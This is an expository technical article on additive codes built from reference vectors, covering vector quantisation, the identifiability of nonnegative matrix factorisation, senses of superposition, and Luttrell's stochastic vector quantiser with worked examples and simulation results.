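# Additive codes built from reference vectors: when each active unit stands for an identifiable part of the input

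## How a code can add up to its input

An additive code represents each input as a sum of stored vectors. It consists of *units*, each of which is either active or inactive for a given input. Each active unit has a fixed *reference vector* and an *activity*, a number that measures how strongly the unit is active. The unit adds the product of the two, its *contribution*, to the sum. Remote-sensing researchers use codes of this kind to estimate which materials lie under one pixel of an image of the ground, and researchers who study language models use another, the sparse autoencoder, to search a network's internal signals for concepts. Both groups hope that each active unit stands for a *constituent* of the input, a part that actually went into it. Addition alone does not guarantee this, and most of the theory of these codes concerns what other conditions are needed.

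Any such code has an *encoder*, which turns the input x into activities, and a *decoder*, which turns the activities back into an approximate copy, x̂. The *reconstruction error* measures the difference between x and x̂, usually as the squared distance ‖x − x̂‖² averaged over the data. Training adjusts the code to make this error small, an objective that has no term for the input's constituents.

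### One winner for the whole input

The simplest code of this family is the vector quantiser, a standard tool for compressing speech and images. It stores a list of M vectors, called the code book. The encoder compares the input with every vector and outputs the index of the nearest one, and the decoder looks that vector up. Aalto University's *vector quantization*, a chapter of an online textbook on speech processing, gives the goal as choosing code vectors c₁, c₂, … to minimise the average of minₖ ‖x − cₖ‖² over all inputs x. The inner minimum means that only one unit, the one with the nearest code vector, represents each input.

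No formula gives the best code book directly, so engineers improve it in steps. Gray, in *Vector Quantization*, a survey of the method, derives two conditions that an optimal quantiser must meet. Given the code book, the encoder must assign each input to its nearest code vector. Given those assignments, each code vector must sit at the centroid of its inputs, which for squared error is simply their mean. Alternating the two steps never increases the average error, and this alternation is the usual training algorithm. (Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising maps are also single-winner codes, with the units laid out so that neighbours hold similar vectors.)

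Saying what each unit did is trivial here, since the winner supplied the entire reconstruction. But each unit has to stand for an entire input. If a picture shows a cup and a plate, each combination of their positions needs a separate code vector. A quantiser that uses one bit per coordinate needs 2¹⁶ = 65,536 code vectors for a block of 16 numbers and more than four billion for a block of 32. In *Using Stochastic Encoders to Discover Structure in Data* (2018), the full version of a conference paper from 2000, Stephen Luttrell calls such quantisers useless for very high-dimensional inputs such as images. The usual remedy was to divide the input into smaller blocks by hand and quantise each block separately. Luttrell, whose stochastic vector quantiser is the earliest code treated at length below, wanted the input to be divided automatically.

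Coding each part of the input separately can greatly reduce the number of units needed. *Self-Organised Factorial Encoding of a Toroidal Manifold* (Luttrell, 2018; submitted to a journal in 1998) illustrates this with an input that has two independent coordinates, each divided into 20 intervals. A *joint code*, in which each unit stands for a combination of the two values, needs 20 × 20 = 400 units. A *factorial code*, in which each unit responds to only one coordinate, needs 20 + 20 = 40. However, the factorial code requires two units to be active at once, and the decoder needs a rule for combining them.

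### From one winner to a sum

The rule in an additive code is addition. With activities a₁, …, a_M and reference vectors w₁, …, w_M, the reconstruction is

x̂ = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_M w_M.

The vector quantiser is the special case in which one activity equals 1 and all the others equal 0.

One useful property follows at once. Silence unit i, hold the other activities where they are, and the reconstruction changes by exactly aᵢwᵢ. It makes no difference which other units are active or how strongly. The contributions also add up to the whole reconstruction with nothing left over, so one can draw up a complete account of which unit supplied what. (The account covers x̂. If the reconstruction is poor, part of the input belongs to no unit.)

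The output of a general nonlinear decoder can't be divided among its units this way. Suppose a decoder multiplies two activities and outputs a₁a₂v for some vector v. If the activities are 2 and 3, the output is 6v. Silencing either unit removes all 6v, so the two effects add up to 12v, twice the actual output. When two units interact like this, the output has a nonzero mixed second derivative with respect to their activities. *The Hessian Penalty* (2020) proposes training image generators to keep these mixed derivatives small, because when the derivative for a pair of inputs is zero everywhere, changing one input doesn't alter the effect of changing the other.

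In *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*, Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) call a decoder additive if its output is a sum of functions, each depending on its own separate group of activities. They prove that a smooth decoder on the full space of activities is additive if and only if every mixed second derivative between different groups is zero. Their definition is broader than the formula above because a group's share can bend and change shape as its activities vary. With a fixed reference vector, the share can only grow or shrink along one line, and this restriction affects whether the parts can be found.

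### Why the sum does not choose the parts

Suppose the input is the pair of numbers (3,1) and the code has two units. The input can be split as (3,0) + (0,1), as (2,2) + (1,−1), or as (2,0) + (1,1). All three splits reconstruct the input perfectly, and in each one we can say exactly what each unit added.

More data of the same kind need not help identify the reference vectors. *Nonnegative Matrix Factorization for Signal and Data Analytics* (Fu, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the general reason. The data can be written as X = WHᵀ, where W contains the reference vectors and H contains the activities for all inputs. Mixing the reference vectors with any invertible matrix Q and applying the inverse mixing to the activities leaves the product unchanged, so every solution comes with infinitely many others that fit equally well, however large the data set. For example, any two vectors in the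 plane that point along different lines can reproduce every input, as long as the activities may take any value.

We now forbid negative activities and add a second input, (0,1), in which the first part is absent. The table lists the activities each pair of reference vectors would need.

| Reference vectors | Activities for (3,1) | Activities for (0,1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (3,0) and (0,1) | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
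| (2,2) and (1,−1) | 1 and 1 | ¼ and −½ |
| (2,0) and (1,1) | 1 and 1 | −½ and 1 |

The last two pairs can produce the second input, (0,1), only with a negative activity, so the ban on negative activities excludes them. All three pairs would fit that input if negative activities were allowed, and the ban would exclude none of them without that input.

Reproducing both inputs doesn't yet single out (3,0) and (0,1), though, because (3,c) and (0,1) also reproduce them for any c between 0 and 1. With c = ½, for example, the input (3,1) has activities 1 and ½. At c = 1 the first unit's reference vector is the whole input (3,1), which makes it a joint code for the two parts. *Partial Identifiability for Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2022) describes the general case. If one column of a factor is nonzero wherever another is, a little of the second can be subtracted from the first without making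 any entry negative, and the other factor can be adjusted to compensate. Here the second part is present in every input that contains the first, so some of it can be moved into the first unit's reference vector and the code will still reproduce both inputs.

Adding a third input, (3,0), removes the ambiguity. To produce it from (3,c) and (0,1), the second unit needs an activity of −c, so c cannot be positive. If the reference vectors cannot have negative entries either, c is 0 and only the original pair remains, apart from the order of the units and the scale of each vector. The data now contain each part on its own, a requirement called separability. *Robustness of Minimum-Volume Nonnegative Matrix Factorization under an Expanded Sufficiently Scattered Condition* (2025) traces separability to the analysis of images taken in many wavelengths, where it means that for each material, some pixel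 shows only that material.

Even pure examples do not always identify the parts. If the true parts were (2,1) and (1,2), the vectors (1,0) and (0,1) would fit just as well, even if the data included each part alone. Their activities would be 2 and 1 for the part (2,1), and 1 and 2 for the part (1,2). This ambiguity does not arise in the running example because neither part has a nonzero entry where the other does.

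*Theorems on Positive Data* (Laurberg, Christensen and colleagues, 2008) gives a three-part example that is more worrying for anyone hoping to find constituents. The paper proves that a unique answer requires, for every ordered pair of parts, an input in which the first is absent and the second present, or inputs that come arbitrarily close to this. It then shows that this condition is not sufficient. The inputs (0,1,1), (1,0,1) and (1,1,0) can be coded exactly, without negative numbers, in two ways. One code has three parts, one per coordinate, with two present in each input. The other, a joint code, has a unit for each complete input, with one active at a time. A preference for few active units would favour the joint code. Adding the input (3,1,1) rules out the joint code, because the three old inputs can produce (3,1,1) only if the first has an activity of −½.

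The data and some constraint beyond addition therefore determine the parts together. One such constraint is non-negativity. Another is sparsity, which requires that few units be active at a time and can produce a different set of parts.

Additivity does more to identify the parts of an input when their contributions are nonlinear. Lachapelle and colleagues prove that an additive decoder that perfectly reconstructs its training data also recovers the true groups, up to reordering and a relabelling within each group, if the true contributions are nonlinear enough and a few conditions on smoothness and the range of the data hold. The intuition is that mixing two nonlinear contributions generally creates an interaction, which an additive decoder cannot reproduce. They tested this by training networks with additive and non-additive decoders on images of two balls, and both kinds reconstructed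 the images well. On a score out of 100 for how well the learned groups matched the balls' true positions, the additive decoders averaged 91.5 and the non-additive ones 70.6 when the balls moved only vertically. When the balls moved freely and independently, the averages were 92.2 and 53.9.

The same paper shows why this guarantee doesn't cover codes with fixed reference vectors, whose accounts are the easiest to read. Their contributions are straight lines, so all second derivatives are zero and the theorem's central assumption fails. Mixing these contributions only gives more straight lines.

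### Three senses of "identifiable"

Identifying what a unit added differs from identifying the parts of the input, though the two are easy to confuse. There are three different claims to distinguish.

*Attribution* is the claim that one can say what each unit in a trained code added. It holds for every additive code, including the one that splits (3,1) into (2,2) and (1,−1).

*Uniqueness* is the claim that only one set of reference vectors fits the data, apart from order and scale. The exception for scale is unavoidable because the vector (3,0) with activity 1 makes the same contribution as the vector (1,0) with activity 3. Uniqueness depends on the data and the constraints, as the three inputs above show, and is separate from being able to recover the activities. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a code's values can be readable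 through a known set of directions even when the data do not determine those directions.

*Correspondence* is the claim that the reference vectors match the constituents of the input. It assumes that the inputs were formed by adding such parts. When one object hides another in a photograph, the pixels where they overlap show the nearer object, not the sum of the two, so a factorisation of such photographs could be unique but wrong. A factorisation can also be right without being unique. A code trained on (3,1) and (0,1) might settle on (3,0) and (0,1), and these might be the true parts, but those two inputs would not be enough to establish that.

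How much this matters depends on the purpose. Laurberg and colleagues distinguish users who believe the model describes nature, so that its factors have a physical meaning, from users who only need it to capture what interests them. For someone compressing (3,1), two exact splits are equally good if their activities take the same space to store. Someone who wants to report that the input contains 3 of one thing and 1 of another needs all three claims to be true.

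### Reading activities, and two senses of "superposition"

Often one has only the summed vector, without the activities from the encoder, and wants to know how active a given unit was. This is easy if the reference vectors are orthogonal, meaning at right angles to one another. The dot product of the sum with wᵢ, divided by the squared length of wᵢ, equals aᵢ, because every other reference vector has a dot product of zero with wᵢ.

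If the vectors overlap, the same projection gives

aᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ aⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)/‖wᵢ‖².

The extra terms are cross-talk from the other active units. With the pair (2,0) and (1,1), both activities for the input (3,1) are 1, yet projecting onto (2,0) gives 1.5 and projecting onto (1,1) gives 2. In this small case, a different linear rule recovers the correct values, with half the difference of the two coordinates giving the first activity and the second coordinate giving the other. The vectors (2,2) and (1,−1) are orthogonal, so projecting onto them gives their activities exactly, but that is no evidence that they are real parts of the input.

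An m-dimensional space can have at most m mutually orthogonal directions. In a code with more than m reference vectors, some must overlap, and no linear rule can recover every combination of activities. Two uses of the word "superposition" differ on this point.

In the older use, superposition is the summing of vectors, and *additive superposition* is a safer name for it. Luttrell describes his decoder as a superposition of reconstruction vectors in this sense. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) cite a 1990 definition by the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, under which the representation of "A and B" is the representation of A plus the representation of B. They tested this on an image-recognition network by comparing its response to a picture of an elephant and a pink ball with the sum of its responses to separate pictures of each. Over ten such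 examples, the summed responses matched the responses to the combined pictures better than a baseline did (p < 10⁻⁵), while the same test on raw pixels showed no significant improvement over the baseline (p ≈ 0.88).

The *superposition hypothesis* is a stronger and more specific claim than additivity. As *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes it, the hypothesis is that a neural network stores more features (properties of its input) than it has dimensions, along directions that are almost but not quite orthogonal. Each active feature then looks like faint activity of others, which the network can tolerate if features are rarely active together. An additive code needs neither the extra features nor the interference. For example, writing (3,1) as (3,0) + (0,1) uses two orthogonal vectors in two dimensions, so they don't interfere.

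Shi and colleagues work through a small example: three unit-length vectors in a plane, at 120 degrees to one another, with non-negative activities. If only the first unit is active, with activity t, projecting the sum onto each vector gives t for the first unit and −t/2 for each of the others. Setting the negative readings to zero removes the cross-talk, so two dimensions carry three activities without error. If all three units are equally active, their contributions cancel and the sum is zero, so no decoder can distinguish that input from one with no active units.

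## Luttrell's stochastic vector quantiser and its additive constraint

Stephen Luttrell's stochastic vector quantiser has the same kind of code book as an ordinary quantiser but uses it several times for each input. The encoder draws n units at random, with probabilities that depend on the input, and the decoder averages their reference vectors. Luttrell developed the method in the 1990s to automate the division of inputs into blocks.

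### From whole inputs to blocks

If an input has d independent coordinates and the code must distinguish k values of each, a joint code needs kᵈ units and a factorial code needs only k × d. As Luttrell (2018) notes in *Self-Organising Stochastic Encoders*, the text of a 1999 talk, the number of units grows exponentially with the dimension of the input for a joint code and linearly for a factorial code.

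In *Stochastic Vector Quantisers*, Luttrell (2018) objects to the usual remedy of cutting images into blocks by hand for two reasons. The edges of the blocks show in the reconstructed image. More fundamentally, the values inside a good block correlate much more strongly with each other than with values outside it, and blocks chosen in advance are not guaranteed to have this property. Blocks of neighbouring pixels usually do, but if someone shuffled the pixels of every image in the same way, square blocks would separate correlated pixels, even though the images still held the same information. Luttrell concludes that the training data should determine the blocks.

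### The folded Markov chain

The theory starts from what Luttrell calls a folded Markov chain. An encoder samples a code y given the input x, and a decoder samples a reconstruction x′ given y. The chain is Markov because x′ depends on x only through y, and "folded" because x and x′ lie in the same space.

The encoder is Pr(y|x), the probability of each code given the input. Bayes' theorem then determines the decoder, Pr(x|y), the probability of each input given the code. Decoding draws a new input at random, choosing each with the probability that it produced the code.

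The distortion D is the average of ‖x − x′‖² over inputs, codes and reconstructions. Once we know the code, x and x′ are two independent draws from the same distribution, and the mean squared distance between two such draws is twice their variance. So

D = 2 × the average of ‖x − c(y)‖²,

where c(y) is the centroid of the inputs that lead to code y, each weighted by its probability. A decoder that always output the centroid would make half this error, but the factor of 2 stays in all of Luttrell's formulas.

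If nothing restricts the encoder, minimising D removes the randomness. The error for one input is an average over codes, weighted by Pr(y|x), and it is smallest when all the weight goes to the code with the nearest centroid, which gives the ordinary vector quantiser. Luttrell (2018), in *Using Self-Organising Mappings to Learn the Structure of Data Manifolds*, adds that an unrestricted encoder could even be lossless without discovering any structure in the data. The method therefore depends on limiting the encoder and decoder in a useful way.

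### Two constraints

Luttrell restricts both halves of the chain. The code becomes a list of n unit indices, y₁ to yₙ, each between 1 and M, where M is the size of the code book. The encoder draws them independently from the same set of probabilities:

Pr(y₁, …, yₙ|x) = Pr(y₁|x) × … × Pr(yₙ|x).

The decoder averages the corresponding reference vectors:

x̂ = (w(y₁) + … + w(yₙ))/n.

The order of the draws doesn't matter, so the code is a count for each unit. A unit drawn 7 times out of 20 has an activity of 7/20 and contributes 0.35 times its reference vector. The code is additive, so attribution works as it does for any other additive code. The activities are never negative and always sum to 1.

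The summing decoder is a severe restriction. An unrestricted decoder could store a separate reconstruction for every possible set of counts, which is more than three billion reconstructions for M = 16 and n = 20, settings that Luttrell used in several simulations. The summing decoder stores only 16 vectors, and each has to be useful when added to the vectors of whichever other units the encoder draws.

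Neither constraint says which units should handle which part of the input. All the draws use one code book, and any division of labour among the units has to develop in training. Luttrell contrasts this with multiple cause vector quantisation, in which the designer sets up separate code books at the outset. (Cooperative vector quantisation, which comes up below with the bars test, also adds vectors from separate code books.)

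Independent draws can miss part of the input. If an input has two parts and the unit for each has probability ½, all n draws land on the same unit with probability 2/2ⁿ. This probability is ½ for two draws, ¼ for three, and about 1 in 524,000 for twenty.

### Deriving the bound

Take a fixed input x and let μ(x) be the average reference vector that the encoder draws for it:

μ(x) = Σ Pr(y|x) w(y), summed over the M units.

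Let V(x) be the variance of a single draw, Σ Pr(y|x)‖w(y) − μ(x)‖². Averaging n independent draws leaves the mean at μ(x) and divides the variance by n. The expected squared error of the reconstruction is therefore

‖x − μ(x)‖² + V(x)/n.

The first term is the error of the mean, which would remain after any number of draws. The second is sampling noise.

Luttrell writes the same quantity in another form. Doubled to match D and averaged over all inputs, it equals D₁ + D₂, where

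D₁ = (2/n) × the average of Σ Pr(y|x)‖x − w(y)‖²

D₂ = (2(n − 1)/n) × the average of ‖x − μ(x)‖².

The two forms agree because Σ Pr(y|x)‖x − w(y)‖² equals V(x) + ‖x − μ(x)‖². D₁ therefore contains all of the sampling noise and 1/n of the error of the mean, so it is pure noise only when μ(x) = x. D₂ contains the rest of that error.

D₁ averages squared distances, which can't cancel. D₂ averages vectors before squaring, so an error in one direction can offset an error in another. *A Self-Organising Neural Network for Processing Data from Multiple Sensors* (Luttrell, 2018), a draft that accompanied a talk in 1995, calls the first kind of sum incoherent and the second coherent, terms borrowed from the description of waves.

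The 1995 draft shows that D = D₁ + D₂ − D₃, where D₃ cannot be negative, so D₁ + D₂ is an upper bound on D. D₃ is twice the average squared distance between two reconstructions of the same list of draws. One is the centroid of the inputs that could have produced the list, and the other is the plain average of the reference vectors. D₁ + D₂ measures the error of the summing decoder, and the best possible decoder can't do worse than that. With one draw and each reference vector at its centroid, the two decoders are the same and D₃ is zero.

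### A worked example: the input (1,1)

Let the input be (1,1), and let two units have the reference vectors (2,0) and (0,2), each chosen with probability ½. The expected value of a draw is (1,1), the same as the input, so D₂ is 0 for any number of draws n. Each reference vector is at squared distance 2 from the input, so D₁ = 4/n, which is 4 for one draw and 0.2 for twenty. A single draw reconstructs the input as (2,0) or (0,2). Twenty draws might split 11 to 9 and average to (1.1, 0.9). The reference vectors are twice as long as the parts (1,0) and (0,1) because each unit gets half the activity.

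The reconstruction is so noisy because the draws are independent. If the encoder's two draws always picked different units, it would reconstruct (1,1) exactly. Luttrell's derivation also covers dependent draws, for which D₂ is an average of dot products between the errors of two draws and can be negative. In this example D₂ would be −2, which cancels a D₁ of 2.

A single unit at (1,1) would also have no error, even with one draw, but it would represent only that combination. To see when separate units are worth having, suppose an input has two parts, each taking one of three forms. Each form has its own coordinate, so there are six coordinates and nine possible inputs, each with two 1s and four 0s.

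One option is to use six units, one per form, each with a 2 in its own coordinate and zeros elsewhere. Every input is then equivalent to the (1,1) example, and D₁ + D₂ is again 4/n. Another option is a joint code with nine units, one for each whole input, which has no error. If a joint code has only six units, some must cover more than one input. With one winner per input, the lowest possible average squared error is then 1/3, or 0.67 on Luttrell's doubled scale.

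| Code | Units | D₁ + D₂, one draw | Three draws | Twenty draws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One unit per form | 6 | 4 | 1.33 | 0.2 |
| Joint code, some inputs sharing a unit | 6 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Joint code, one unit per input | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With six units, the separate code wins if there are enough draws. With nine units it never wins. Luttrell describes the same trade-off for the data he studied: for a code book of fixed size, increasing n eventually favours a factorial code, and for a fixed n, increasing M eventually favours a joint one. (The solution for inputs on a torus, in the next section, shows where one gives way to the other.)

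The objective has no term for the constituents, so the code that matches them scores best here only while the code book has too few units to assign one to each combination.

Requiring the activities to sum to 1 adds another assumption about the data. Suppose the second part can be absent, so that (1,0) is also a possible input. No weighted average of (2,0) and (0,2) equals (1,0), and the nearest is (1.5, 0.5). A third unit with the reference vector (0,0) would fix this by taking half of the draws and contributing nothing. Without such a unit, the code suits inputs that always have the same number of parts at the same strength, like the pairs of equal objects in Luttrell's simulations.

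### From one draw to infinitely many

When n = 1, the factor n − 1 is zero, so D₂ vanishes and leaves twice the average of Σ Pr(y|x)‖x − w(y)‖². This is the objective of the folded Markov chain with a single index as its code, and minimising it gives the ordinary quantiser. When n is greater than 1, spreading the probability over several units can reduce the error, so the encoder generally stays random after training. This distinguishes the method from schemes that add randomness only to help train an ordinary quantiser.

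Luttrell (2018), in *Some Theoretical Properties of a Network of Discretely Firing Neurons*, works out how the change happens for inputs spread evenly along a line, with one unit per unit of length. With one draw, each unit alone covers an interval of length 1. With n draws, neighbouring units overlap in a zone of width (n − 1)/n around each boundary, which is 0.5 for two draws and 0.95 for twenty. Across this zone, the probability shifts steadily from one unit to the other. The reconstruction of an input in the zone lies somewhere between two reference vectors, depending on how the draws divide. If the density of inputs is 1, D₁ + D₂ per unit of length falls from 0.167 with one draw to 0.125 with two and 0.016 with twenty.

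As n grows further, the factor 2/n in front of D₁ shrinks its contribution towards zero, and D₂ dominates. The goal is then only to make μ(x) equal x, which many sets of reference vectors can achieve. In a plane, any triangle that encloses the data works, because every point inside a triangle is a weighted average of its corners. In general, one more vector than there are dimensions is enough. The best set of reference vectors is therefore not unique, as in the examples of the previous section.

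With finite n, sampling noise adds more error to some of these solutions than to others. For an input at 0 on a line, reference vectors at −10 and 10 average to the input, as do vectors at −1 and 1. With twenty draws, D₁ + D₂ is 10 for the first pair and 0.1 for the second. Minimising this sum therefore favours reference vectors close to the inputs that use them. This can decide between solutions with the same error of the mean, but it does so by accuracy, which need not reflect how the inputs arose.

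In Luttrell's simulations, large n always led to a form of principal components analysis, which describes data along its directions of greatest variance. The probabilities then depended on the whole input, so the units did not divide it up. Codes that do divide the input can appear at intermediate n, where D₁ and D₂ are of similar size. Luttrell gives no general rule for finding this range. M and n have to be chosen to suit each problem, and the outcome depends critically on how they interact with the statistics of the data.

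The objective also tends to produce sparse codes. Luttrell compares it with the objective of the Helmholtz machine, a neural network that learns to infer hidden causes and generate data from them. The Helmholtz machine's objective includes a term that rewards uncertainty about the code once the input is known. Luttrell argues that his objective produces more deterministic codes because it lacks this term, so few units are able to fire for a given input.

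### Where the reference vectors settle

If the probabilities are fixed, D₁ + D₂ is lowest when its derivative with respect to every reference vector is zero. Luttrell's stationarity condition for unit y is

n c(y) = w(y) + (n − 1) × the average of μ(x) over the inputs that fire unit y,

where each input counts in proportion to how often it fires the unit, and c(y) is the centroid of those inputs. Rearranged, it becomes

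w(y) = c(y) + (n − 1) × the average of x − μ(x) over the same inputs.

With one draw, the reference vector is the centroid, as in the ordinary quantiser. With more draws, it also compensates for what the average reconstruction leaves out. Because μ(x) depends on all the reference vectors, they must satisfy all M of these equations simultaneously.

The vectors (2,0) and (0,2) fail this test if (1,1) is the only input. Their average already equals the input, so the correction is zero and both vectors should move to the centroid, which is (1,1). They stay apart only if there are other inputs that combine each part with different parts.

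The set of nine inputs provides these. With twenty draws and the probabilities still at one half, the condition gives each unit an entry of about 1.60 for its own form, −0.30 for each of the two rival forms and 0.33 for each form of the other part. This lowers D₁ + D₂ from 0.20 to 0.13, but the reference vector is no longer an exact copy of a constituent. Because the activities always sum to 1, the code cannot represent the average input separately, and every reference vector includes it. Subtracting this average, which is 1/3 in every coordinate, leaves 1.27 for the unit's own form, −0.63 for each rival and exactly zero for the other part. In this example, the reference vectors therefore separate the two parts, but a reader can see this only after subtracting the average.

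### Training the encoder

A second stationarity condition governs the probabilities. Luttrell shows that the best Pr(y|x) is a piecewise linear function of x, made of flat or sloping pieces like the ramps between neighbouring units on the line. This allows exact solutions for simple data. For the simulations, Luttrell uses a fixed formula instead. Each unit has a weight vector u(y) and a bias b(y), and computes a sigmoid, an S-shaped function with values between 0 and 1:

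Q(y|x) = 1/(1 + exp(−u(y)·x − b(y))).

Dividing each unit's Q(y|x) by the total over all units gives its probability, Pr(y|x) = Q(y|x)/Σ Q(y′|x). The units therefore compete, since one can gain probability only if others lose it. The weight vector determines when a unit fires and the reference vector determines what it adds, and training adjusts them separately. The sigmoid formula cannot in general match the ideal piecewise linear solution, so the error it reaches is a looser bound on D. Luttrell justifies using the sigmoid by the quality of the results.

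Training is by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights, biases and reference vectors in the direction that reduces D₁ + D₂. For a single input, the change in a reference vector is proportional to

Pr(y|x) × [x − w(y) + (n − 1)(x − μ(x))].

The first difference moves the unit's own vector towards the input. The second corrects the combined error of all the units, and its weight grows with n. Training requires no random draws, because the formula for D₁ + D₂ already averages over them.

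Luttrell's algorithm scales the gradients so that ε controls the size of each step. A typical run uses ε = 0.2 for a few hundred steps and then 0.1 for a few hundred more. Luttrell says no general rule for this schedule is possible, because it depends so much on the training data. He also says the parameters being trained keep jumping about near a stationary point and never settle completely.

Making all the units compete scales poorly to very large inputs. The 1995 draft therefore has units compete within overlapping neighbourhoods and averages the resulting probabilities. It also lets some probability leak from each unit to those nearby. Leakage makes the reconstruction worse unless neighbouring units have similar reference vectors, so training tends to arrange similar units side by side, much as in Kohonen's self-organising maps.

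### Publication history

Luttrell's 1994 paper in *Neural Computation* presented the theory of the folded Markov chain for codes with a single draw. The draft for the 1995 talk at a conference in Snowbird already contains the bound for several draws. A derivation appeared in print in 1997 as a chapter in a book on the mathematics of neural networks.

According to notes on the manuscripts, journals rejected three of the longer accounts, but each underpins several papers published later. Luttrell submitted the paper on discretely firing neurons to a special issue of *Neurocomputing* in January 1998, the analysis of the torus to *Neural Computation* that May, and *Stochastic Vector Quantisers* to a special issue of *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in July 1999. A book chapter and a conference paper on the method came out in 1999, and a short paper on using it to discover structure in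 data was presented at a conference at Warwick in December 2000. The available copies of the manuscripts carry dates from 2018.

Luttrell also extended the method by linking quantisers in a chain, where each quantiser takes the probabilities from the previous one as its input. In Luttrell's work on data fusion, which combines measurements from several sources, successive stages of the chain discard more and more of the small variations in the data. The later stages can also affect how the first stage divides its input.

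## What the quantiser's units learn from objects, a torus and mixed signals

In the nine-input example, separate units for the parts did best when the code book was too small to hold every combination. Luttrell also tried the quantiser on a harder case, where each input had two objects placed on a line of 24 pixels. Most of these simulations use synthetic data, which suits a test of whether units correspond to parts of the input, because the parts are known in advance. Luttrell reports the results mainly as pictures of the trained reference vectors, with a few sentences of description and no scores.

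### Two objects in independent positions

Each object is a Gaussian hump with a peak of 1 and a half-width of 1.5 pixels. The line wraps round, so a hump that runs off one end continues at the other. Every input is the sum of two humps. In the first experiment, their positions are independent random integers from 1 to 24. This gives 300 different inputs, because swapping the two humps leaves the input unchanged.

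The quantiser had 16 units and drew 20 times per input. Training took 1,000 steps (500 in Luttrell's earlier account of the same experiment). The reference vectors were initially disordered, but each settled into a single hump at a definite position, wide enough for the 16 of them to cover the whole line.

Each unit learned a single hump, but only one input in 24 shows a single hump, when the two objects coincide. All the others show two, so the units did not learn by copying inputs. The result is a factorial code in which each unit stands for an object at a particular place. No unit stands for "the first object", which would be meaningless because the objects are identical.

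As in the (1,1) example, each reference vector has to be about twice the height of the object. When the two objects coincide, one unit can receive all the draws, and its vector then reproduces the double-height hump in the input.

In a similar run with noise, Luttrell used 10 units, 10 draws and several independently placed humps, and added a random amount between 0 and 0.5 to every pixel. Each unit again learned one localised hump.

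### Correlated positions

Luttrell then placed the second object between 4 and 8 pixels from the first. This leaves 120 different inputs, so a joint code has fewer combinations to cover. With the same 16 units, 20 draws and 1,000 steps, most units still learned single objects, but a few responded to both objects together. The description gives no count beyond "a few". (Sparse autoencoders have a related fault, feature absorption, which comes up below.)

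Adding a second quantiser repaired the code. It had the same number of units and draws as the first and took the first quantiser's 16 probabilities as its input. Training minimised the unweighted sum of the two quantisers' errors. When each object has its own unit, two of the probabilities are typically ½ and the rest are close to zero. When one unit covers both objects, its probability can be 1 and the other fifteen zero. Two lists of the first kind that share no unit are at squared distance 1, while two different lists of the second kind are at squared distance 2. Because lists of the first kind are closer together, the second quantiser can reproduce them with less error, so minimising the total error pushes the first quantiser towards separate units.

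This mechanism rewards any code that spreads its probability over several units, whether or not those units stand for objects. Here, that code happened to be the factorial one.

Reducing the number of draws to three, with a single quantiser and 2,000 training steps, produced a joint code, in which each reference vector showed a pair of humps at definite positions. A factorial code does badly with so few draws. One time in four, all three would land on the same unit, and the reconstruction would show one object at double height and omit the other. Otherwise the draws would split two to one, giving one object 4/3 of its height and the other 2/3. With 20 draws, a factorial code almost never misses an object, and the split is usually close to even.

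For objects that don't overlap, the expected squared error from sampling alone is 1/n of the input's squared length, where n is the number of draws: a third with three draws and a twentieth with twenty. A joint unit avoids this noise because its vector contains both humps, so every draw adds both. Its error comes from sharing 16 units among 120 inputs.

Luttrell calls the third type of code invariant. It appeared when the number of draws stayed at three but a second quantiser had much more weight than the first. The weight started at 5 and rose to 10, 20 and finally 40, with 500 steps at each value. These numbers overstate the imbalance, because the first quantiser's inputs are on a much larger scale than the probabilities. Early in training, the second quantiser made the code factorial when it would otherwise have been joint. As its weight increased, the units began to respond to the midpoint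 of the pair regardless of the separation, and each reference vector became one broad hump.

By then, the pressure towards spread-out probabilities had removed information. Many units had a significant probability of firing for each input, and the code no longer recorded how far apart the objects were. Luttrell warns that too much weight on the later stages can make an earlier stage give the same output for every input. The next stage can then reproduce that output with almost no error.

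| Object positions | Quantisers | Draws | Reference vectors after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | One | 20 | One object each |
| 4 to 8 pixels apart | One | 20 | Mostly one object, a few with both |
| 4 to 8 pixels apart | Two, equal weight | 20 | One object each |
| 4 to 8 pixels apart | One | 3 | Both objects, at definite positions |
| 4 to 8 pixels apart | Two, second weighted 5 to 40 | 3 | One broad hump for a midpoint |

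The last four rows use the same kind of data. Attribution holds in all of them, but only the code with two equally weighted quantisers has a clean match between units and objects. A broad hump for a midpoint looks like neither an object nor any actual pair. Luttrell accepts that different settings give different networks and says the user must choose when there is no prior reason to prefer one solution.

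An invariant code can be the right choice. Luttrell's *Invariant Stochastic Encoders* uses one to recover a weak signal hidden by a jammer, a strong source of interference. In the simulated data, the jammer's amplitude is as high as 1 and the signal's is at most about 0.03. The aim is to encode only the jammer, with no unit standing for the signal, and then subtract the reconstruction from the input to leave the signal.

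It is harder to say which property of the correlated positions contaminated the factorial code. The cause could be that some combinations of positions are more common than others, which breaks statistical independence, or that many combinations never occur at all. A hump at one position rules out 14 of the 24 positions for the other, including its own, so no input shows a single hump. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) develops a theory of when the units of a network specialise in single sources. Its central condition, range independence, concerns which combinations of values can occur, not how often they occur. Much of the theory concerns linear networks, so it does not apply directly to Luttrell's quantiser, but it suggests that making some separations between the humps rare without excluding any would help distinguish the two explanations.

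### The torus

Luttrell also worked out by algebra when a factorial code beats a joint one, for inputs of the form

x = (cos θ₁, sin θ₁, cos θ₂, sin θ₂),

where the two angles are independent and uniformly distributed. These inputs lie on a torus, the surface of a ring, with one angle for each way round. The sum of two sine waves with fixed amplitudes and frequencies but random phases gives data of this kind.

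In the joint code, each unit covers a small patch of the torus. In the factorial code, half the units encode θ₁ and the other half θ₂, so each covers a collar that runs all the way round in one direction, and two crossing collars specify a patch. A unit for the first angle has the reference vector (r cos a, r sin a, 0, 0), where the zeros are the coordinates of the other circle, so it differs from a point on its own circle only in length. With many units and n draws, r is about 2n/(n + 1), or 1.9 for twenty draws, because each circle gets only half the draws.

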